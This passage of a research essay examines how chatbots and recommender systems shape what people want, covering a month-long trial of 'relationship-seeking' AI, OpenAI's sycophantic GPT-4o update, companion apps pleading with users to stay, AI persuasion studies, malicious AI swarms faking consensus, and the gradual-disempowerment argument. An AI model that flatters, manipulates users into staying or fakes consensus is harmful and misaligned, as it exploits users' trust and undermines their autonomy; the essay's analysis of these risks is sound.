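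To vary the friendliness, the researchers changed the model's internal activity while it was generating text:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model, $v$ is a direction associated with relationship-seeking behaviour, and $\lambda$ is the dose. At a dose of 1, the AI joked, claimed to have feelings and disclosed things about itself. At −1 it was cold and formal. The table compares the positive-dose versions with the negative-dose versions on 100-point scales.

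| Outcome | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first conversation | +11 |
| Engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| Helpful, whole month | No clear difference |
| Sad when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intends to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Developers usually train chatbots on ratings of single conversations, and the first two rows suggest that such ratings exaggerate how much people will enjoy a friendly AI later. People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less as the month went on. Yet sadness at the end of conversations, which the researchers used as their main sign of wanting, rose with every version and rose faster with the relationship-seeking ones.

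Sadness is an imperfect measure of wanting, and it rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Novelty also fades in a friendship as attachment grows, but participants felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially by the relationship-seeking versions, which is not usual in a deepening friendship. A behavioural measure was less clear. At the end, 44% of participants took extra time to say goodbye to the AI, but the relationship-seeking versions did not significantly increase this overall.

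For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. Some would show this pattern by chance, because ratings drift a little over a month, so the comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. In that comparison, the relationship-seeking versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people. The reported odds imply a rise from roughly 21% to 25%. Among people who used these versions and discussed personal matters instead of politics, there was one extra case for every 11.

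The result in the last row of the table comes closer to showing a preference shift than most results on feeds do. Kirk and colleagues asked people before and after the month about their intentions regarding AI companionship in general, not just the model they had used, and controlled for the earlier answers. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. However, some people may have discovered an existing taste for AI company, and the cold versions may have put others off. The researchers asked about intentions when the month ended, so the new intentions could have faded soon afterwards.

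Enjoyment and attachment both peaked at a moderate dose of about 0.5, and the most effusive version put people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was equivalent to a dose of 0.28. Developers who made their chatbots friendlier to get better ratings could therefore unintentionally increase attachment too, at least up to that peak.

### Trials and surveys of well-being

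The month of conversations with relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on participants' emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04), and the data rule out all but small average effects. Participants who talked about personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics. This may be because the political conversations helped, since participants who talked about personal matters ended no worse off than people who had only one conversation.

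*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes another trial, in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and a month later the word games were more habit-forming. With so few people, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

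OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* reports that most users treated ChatGPT like any other tool. The heaviest users tended to be lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on the chatbot, but this may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, to test whether companion use or lower well-being came first. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned, and the researchers corrected for this statistically. They could not rule out events such as a divorce that might lead to both more chatbot use and lower well-being.

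Other research finds benefits. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. De Freitas, who led the study of farewells, had earlier found that AI companions can relieve loneliness. These findings don't conflict with the farewell study, since an app can comfort a user and still try to stop her from leaving.

### Return visits, advertising and lawsuits

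In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says that it doesn't try to hold people's attention. It says it cares more about whether users did what they came to do than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the app is often a sign of success. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

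How often people come back is a reasonable measure for somebody who wants help with a spreadsheet, but a weaker one for somebody who wants company. The withdrawn GPT-4o update brought people back more often, and people who miss an AI they no longer enjoy much may come back too.

Advertising has since given OpenAI another reason to want more conversations. In August 2026, less than 200 days after launch, ads in ChatGPT were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That was less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users, so the incentive was still small. But it is growing, and by October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service, which was available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

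Advertisers can pay for each view of an ad or for each click. According to OpenAI's help page on advertising, the system selects ads partly by the context and intent of the current conversation. If a user has turned on personalisation, it also draws on her wider use of ChatGPT. The baker who asks about her flat loaf could see an ad for a proofing basket. This affects which ads she sees, and is not evidence that OpenAI trains the chatbot to give answers that bring in more advertising money.

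On 14 October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to build users' trust, and had then abused that trust, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections such as parental controls and break reminders. Its account of the GPT-4o update supports part of the allegation, because the company accepts that rewarding users' approval probably made the model more agreeable. But OpenAI describes a mistake that it reversed within days, not the deliberate design that the states allege.

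## The argument that AI could gain influence through herd behaviour without goals of its own

OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o brought people back to ChatGPT more often, but nothing suggests that the model was trying to do this. Training favoured answers that pleased people, which led them to return. Some researchers worry that a similar process could affect whole societies. If people copy one another and companies keep whatever holds attention, AI could shape what people want without any system seeking that influence.

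### The argument in steps

Put together from several sources, the argument runs as follows.

1. People take many of their wants from other people.
2. AI systems increasingly decide which other people, and which of their choices, each person sees.
3. Companies, creators and users keep and copy the systems and content that win attention, and drop the rest.
4. Some of what wins attention also leads people to rely more on AI, or to give it more money, time or authority.
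5. So AI can gain influence over what people want even if no AI system seeks it.

The argument depends on the easily overlooked claim that some of what wins attention also favours AI. If that claim is false, selection for attention might still change culture a great deal, but not in a way that gives AI more influence.

Suppose 1% of posts encourage people to hand decisions over to a chatbot, and in each round of copying these posts gain $w$ times as many copies as the others. If their initial share is $p_0$, their share after $n$ rounds is

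$$p_n = \frac{p_0\,w^n}{p_0\,w^n + 1 - p_0}$$

If posts that favour AI start at 1% of all posts and have a 10% advantage each round ($w = 1.1$), they make up 54% after 50 rounds, without any planning. With no advantage ($w = 1$) they stay at 1%, and with a 10% disadvantage they almost disappear. The argument therefore depends on whether posts that favour AI have an advantage in practice, and for how long.

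### Influence, power and goals

Something has influence over an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it. A poor wheat harvest, for example, influences what people eat. Power is the narrower ability to bring about whichever outcome one aims for. A government that can raise or lower the price of bread as it pleases has power over the price. A harvest has no aims, so it can't have power in this sense. A market can settle how much bread each household eats without anyone having aimed for that result.

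It is harder to say when a machine has a goal. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes one proposal, which treats a system as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour when its actions affected the world differently. A single virus particle fails this test because it does the same thing whether or not a vaccine blocks it. Later generations may evade the vaccine, but only because the variants that happened to evade it survived.

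A recommender system has a goal in a limited sense, since its engineers train it to predict or raise clicks, and retraining changes its behaviour when people click on different things. The argument requires only that it has no goal about its own influence. On these definitions, AI without goals can gain influence but not power. People can also lose power without AI gaining any. If a town's choices come to depend on recommendations that nobody fully controls, its residents have less say over their lives even though nobody else has more.

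### Ideas that no longer need human hosts

*Machine Culture*, by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, describes culture as evolving. People produce different songs, recipes and beliefs, pass them on, and adopt some more than others. AI now takes part at every stage, because generative models add new variants, chatbots pass on knowledge, and recommender systems affect what people learn and from whom.

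An AI system can influence people without aiming to. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the world champion at the board game Go. The quality of professional players' decisions had improved very little since 1950, but it rose suddenly after the match. Players adopted some of AlphaGo's strategies and also began to invent moves unlike either the program's or those people had played before. AlphaGo changed how people played even though its training rewarded only winning. Most players would presumably call that change an improvement, so influence without a goal is not necessarily a threat.

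Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) are much more worried. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that people could lose control of the economy, the state and culture in small steps, "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI. On culture, they point out that ideas have always needed human hosts, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. This limited how harmful a lasting belief could be. The limit weakens if AI systems can create ideas, store them and pass them to one another, because an idea could then outlast the people it harmed.

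A virus that spreads only among people usually does worse if it kills them quickly. If it lives mainly in another species and only occasionally infects people, natural selection doesn't limit how deadly it is to them, but doesn't make it deadlier either. Ideas that spread mainly among AI systems could likewise be harmless to people, or make no sense to them. The comparison supports the claim that a safeguard could weaken, but not the stronger claim that culture would turn against people.

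The paper's closest example to a real case is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users' posted conversations with Sydney and journalists' articles about it became training data for later models. Unrelated models such as Llama 3.1 can adopt a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues present this as an early cultural strain that spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily.

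Sydney persisted without anyone planning it, but it spread because people found it fascinating. Although it drew a huge amount of attention, companies now usually adjust their chatbots to stop the pattern from appearing, so attention alone did not determine what survived.

Influence could also build up around human causes that use AI. Campaigners can already use software to test messages, target feeds and run chatbots, and they could use it to coach a speaker during a conversation. A movement with more supporters would have more data to improve these tools, and better tools would bring it more supporters. This would probably lead to fewer and stronger ideologies, although no AI system had favoured any of them. But the tools would probably improve gradually, and people's defences would improve too, so the overall shift might be modest.

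### Imitated desire

René Girard, a French theorist of literature and religion, made a much stronger version of the claim that people take many of their wants from others. He thought that desire is a triangle in which someone wants an object because another person, the model, wants it. In his account, wanting the same thing makes the two people rivals, and communities relieve the tension by turning on a scapegoat. Freund (2024), in *The age of the algorithmic society*, applies this to recommendations, with AI as the model and its users as the imitators. He argues that more capable AI could intensify the process and threaten people's independence and sense of identity.

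In Girard's triangle, a person wants an object because someone they imitate wants it. A recommender system doesn't quite fit this triangle because it has no desires for users to imitate. Instead, it determines whose desires each user sees.

The theory is also hard to test. Almost anyone who wants something has seen others want it, so a supporter can pick out a model afterwards. A fair test would name the model in advance. Researchers could randomly vary whether someone the participants admire seems to want an object, tell everyone the same facts about its quality, and have them choose in private some weeks later. If the admired person's apparent desire still made a difference, copying for information or approval would be a poor explanation. Music Lab doesn't meet this standard, because listeners may have treated download counts as evidence that a song was good.

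The argument about AI does not need most of Girard's theory. If people copy others' choices because those choices give them information, whoever controls which choices they see can still influence what they do. But that influence is more fragile than it would be if Girard were right, since better information can undo it.

### Whom people see, and what survives

The evidence is better for the claim that AI systems select whom people see. X's feed includes posts from strangers, and some participants in the seven-week experiment on X began to follow accounts the feed had shown them. Brinkmann and colleagues cite a study of Twitter's "who to follow" suggestions, which disproportionately benefited the accounts that were already most popular. A suggested account can matter more than a recommended post because it changes whom someone learns from for months. But people also learn from relatives,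 colleagues and neighbours, and feeds don't control most of those encounters.

Selection for attention is also easy to find. Companies keep the versions of a product that bring users back, and creators produce more of what does well. Brinkmann and colleagues add that people choose among AI models by cost, usefulness, harmfulness and compliance with regulations. These criteria can conflict with selection for attention. For example, someone who picks a chatbot because it finishes her spreadsheet quickly rewards a system that takes up less of her time.

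### How far chatbots can move opinions

Control over what people see matters more if AI can also change their minds. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models try to persuade British adults on 707 political issues, in three experiments with more than 91,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Conversations with GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 10.5 points relative to a control group, compared with 6.9 points for a 200-word message written by the same model.

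A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect on their opinions remained, or roughly three to four points. If opinions have a standard deviation of about 25 points, that is close to the effect Gauthier and colleagues measured after seven weeks on X's algorithmic feed. But each conversation focused on one issue, while the feed covered many.

| Change to the model | Extra persuasion, in points |
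|---|---|
| Telling it to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 drafts, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 drafts, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Giving it information about the person | 0.43 |

Personalisation added surprisingly little to the models' persuasiveness, so there is less reason to fear that AI will persuade people mainly by exploiting what it knows about them. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each draft reply would change the person's mind, and used its predictions to choose among the drafts. Chai Research had used almost the same method to keep users talking. The techniques that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

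In a related trial, short conversations with chatbots also moved voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

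*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared the immediate effects of chatbots and real campaign advertisements on political opinions. Conversations with chatbots raised the share of Americans who supported letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, against 13.5 for a video advertisement. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, though the second comes from an earlier experiment that the researchers adjusted to match their sample. The chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words, while the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, so some of the chatbots' advantage may come from having more time to argue.

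In all these trials, researchers told the models to persuade, so the results show what AI can do for somebody who has a goal and are much weaker evidence about influence that nobody seeks. Hackenburg and colleagues had to ask people what they believed after each conversation to find the most persuasive drafts. Engagement logs don't contain those answers, so training for engagement would make a system more persuasive only if persuasive replies also happened to hold attention.

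### Are people too hard to persuade?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are far less gullible than participants in this debate assume. *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, a summary of his book *Not Born Yesterday*, says that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail because people are good at working out whom to trust.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, draw on Mercier and collect evidence from elections and advertising. A review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had no average effect on how Americans voted in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal impact. Companies that spent 1% more on advertising typically sold only about 0.1% more. Simon and Altay add that people tend to favour their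 own intuitions and experience over what others tell them, even when they have no reason to trust themselves more. If so, people may get fewer of their wants from others than the argument assumes.

The persuasion trials challenge part of this. David Rand, a senior author of both the British study and the voter trial, told Scientific American that the findings are evidence against the idea that political views are exceedingly difficult to change. But participants in such trials have agreed to spend several minutes on a political conversation, which most people outside them have not. Simon similarly argued in Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that deeply held political beliefs remain hard to shift. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) also predicts that most people will keep reading little political news, and that it will be difficult for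 AI to produce lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion.

Two recent experiments suggest that people discount messages more when they suspect the source of taking sides than when they know it is an AI. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that AI-written messages moved support for policies by 9.7 points on average. Telling readers that an AI had written them made no significant difference, although nearly 95% of those readers believed it. By contrast, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT became less persuasive when people were told that its training data leaned towards the other party. Suspicion of bias would be a poor defence against influence without a goal, since a feed that promotes whatever holds attention may not take a side.

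Most of the evidence on campaigns also concerns deliberate attempts to push opinion in one direction. But seeing many people do something can change what seems normal or desirable, even if none of them is trying to persuade anyone. Mercier's own account allows for this. Simon and Altay explain that people readily accept surprising facts, such as the movement of continents, when sources they trust agree. This habit is sensible, but anyone who could fake the agreement could exploit it.

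### AI swarms and the people behind them

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI swarms could exploit herd behaviour. A swarm is a group of AI agents that run many fake accounts, remember what they have said, and coordinate with one another. Older bots repeated the same script and were fairly easy to spot. A swarm could place thousands of different characters in different communities, test which messages work, and spread the successful ones. The result would be a "synthetic consensus", in which messages from one operator appear to come from many independent people.

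There is only weak historical evidence that such campaigns have large effects, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that human labour, crude messages and slow testing held that operation back, and that language models remove these limits. This is plausible, but a cheaper campaign still has to reach people whose views it would change.

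A swarm is also a poor example of influence without goals. In idw's *The next generation of disinformation* (2026), Jonas Kunst, one of the researchers, describes the danger as "a single actor" controlling thousands of profiles. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) defines a swarm as requiring agents to pursue an influence objective together, so a flood of political posts written by AI doesn't count by itself. The most advanced swarms it describes could revise their intermediate objectives and redistribute tasks, but they would still be running a campaign.

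A swarm's influence might continue after it has stopped serving anyone's goal. Schroeder and colleagues fear that fabricated chatter will enter the training data of later models. An operator could lose interest after an election and close every account, but chatbots trained on the swarm's posts could keep repeating its claims.

### Owners and rivals

Companies choose what their systems optimise, so they largely hold the power over them, but the systems can still have effects that the companies did not choose. Facebook could stop rewarding angry reactions whenever it wanted, but there is no sign that anybody there intended the misinformation that came with them.

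Kulveit and colleagues would add that competition limits how owners can use their power. A company that gives up some engagement for its users' sake may lose them to a rival that doesn't. They expect this pressure to grow as AI takes over more work and more decisions. The evidence from platforms is mixed. Facebook's activity did not fall when it stopped promoting anger, and some changes that reduced visits at first increased them later. Owners seem to have more freedom than the pessimistic version of the argument implies, at least for now.

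Another objection is that rival feeds will cancel each other out. If one feed moves its users four points to the left on immigration and another moves a similar group four points to the right, the average opinion stays the same. This is a good reason to doubt that competing systems would all push society towards one political view, but it doesn't apply to effects that the rivals share. If both feeds also add ten minutes a day to their users' viewing, total viewing rises. The opposing shifts on immigration also leave the two groups eight points further apart.

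### Does attention favour AI?

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that some of what wins attention also favours AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI could favour ideas that AI systems easily understand, easily pass on or benefit from. Only the last kind would clearly add to AI's influence. An idea that chatbots repeat easily might be a joke, a recipe or a criticism of chatbots.

People's reactions can also limit AI's influence. Companion apps that begged users to stay made them more inclined to quit, and the friendliest version of the AI in the month-long British trial put people off. Popular posts can attack AI as well as praise it. People are still the main audience for culture, so they can reject ideas that visibly harm them. Companies have a reason to respond as long as people have money to spend.

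Kulveit and colleagues have a serious reply to this, which is that people judge culture by preferences that culture itself shapes. Someone who has come to value an AI companion above her friends may not see losing those friends as a harm. This is the problem of Bob the conspiracy theorist on the scale of a society. But the reply needs evidence that AI actually shifts preferences in this direction. In one experiment, a month of friendly conversations with an AI increased people's intention to seek AI companionship. This is suggestive, but the experiment deliberately made the AI seek a relationship.

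Researchers could measure this advantage by randomly introducing posts that make relying on AI look attractive, along with equally well-made posts about relying on friends or experts, and tracking how often people and AI accounts copy each kind. If the posts favouring AI did better only among AI accounts, Kulveit and colleagues' concern about ideas without human hosts would look more pressing. If they did no better with either group, selection would give AI no particular influence, even if it strongly shaped the rest of culture.

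### Whether manipulation needs a manipulator

It is unclear whether influence that builds up without anyone seeking it counts as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues sort existing definitions of manipulation by four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive if influencing people would raise its reward in training. It has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective, even if it is not conscious. Its influence is covert to the extent that people are unaware of how it is trying to change them. On one account they discuss, the influence is harmful if the person would have been better off overall without it.

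The ten-showing example helps separate these. The planning system gave up early clicks to change the user's tastes. It met a reasonable test for intent, because it would have shown her calm items if her tastes had been fixed. The short-sighted system showed whatever she was most likely to click next, whether or not it changed her tastes.

| Case | Incentive to change the user | Intent to change the user | Covertness | Harm |
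|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted feed that changes her anyway | No | No | Usually | Depends on the change |
| Feed that changes her to gain later clicks | Yes | Yes, by the test above | Usually | Depends on the change |
| Companion app that pleads with her to stay | Possibly | Unknown | Partial, since she sees the plea but not its cause | Likely if she needed to leave |
| Swarm that fakes a consensus | Yes | Yes, at least on its operator's part | Yes | Likely |

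Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a definition of manipulation. They think covertness is probably necessary, because people who know about an influence and accept it are being persuaded, not manipulated. They find intent hard to include because nobody agrees on how to measure it in a machine. But without it, a system that harmed someone once while trying actions at random would count as manipulative. Including harm raises disputes about which changes in beliefs and tastes are bad.

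Under the strictest definitions, the short-sighted feed doesn't manipulate its user, even though the user changes just as much. Carroll and colleagues cite a looser account by the philosopher Marcia Baron, which requires only that a manipulator has an aim and is reckless about how to achieve it. Under this account, a company that trains its recommender system for return visits, learns that the method works by exploiting lapses of self-control, and carries on anyway could count as a manipulator, even if the system has no intentions. Carroll and colleagues also insist that talking about a system's intent doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility.

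Responsibility is harder to assign when influence builds up across many companies, creators and users, none of whom could have foreseen the result. There may be no manipulator, and nobody could then be punished under a law that requires proof of intent. Regulators could still act on the process, for instance by requiring companies to test how their systems affect users before choosing the version that holds the most attention.
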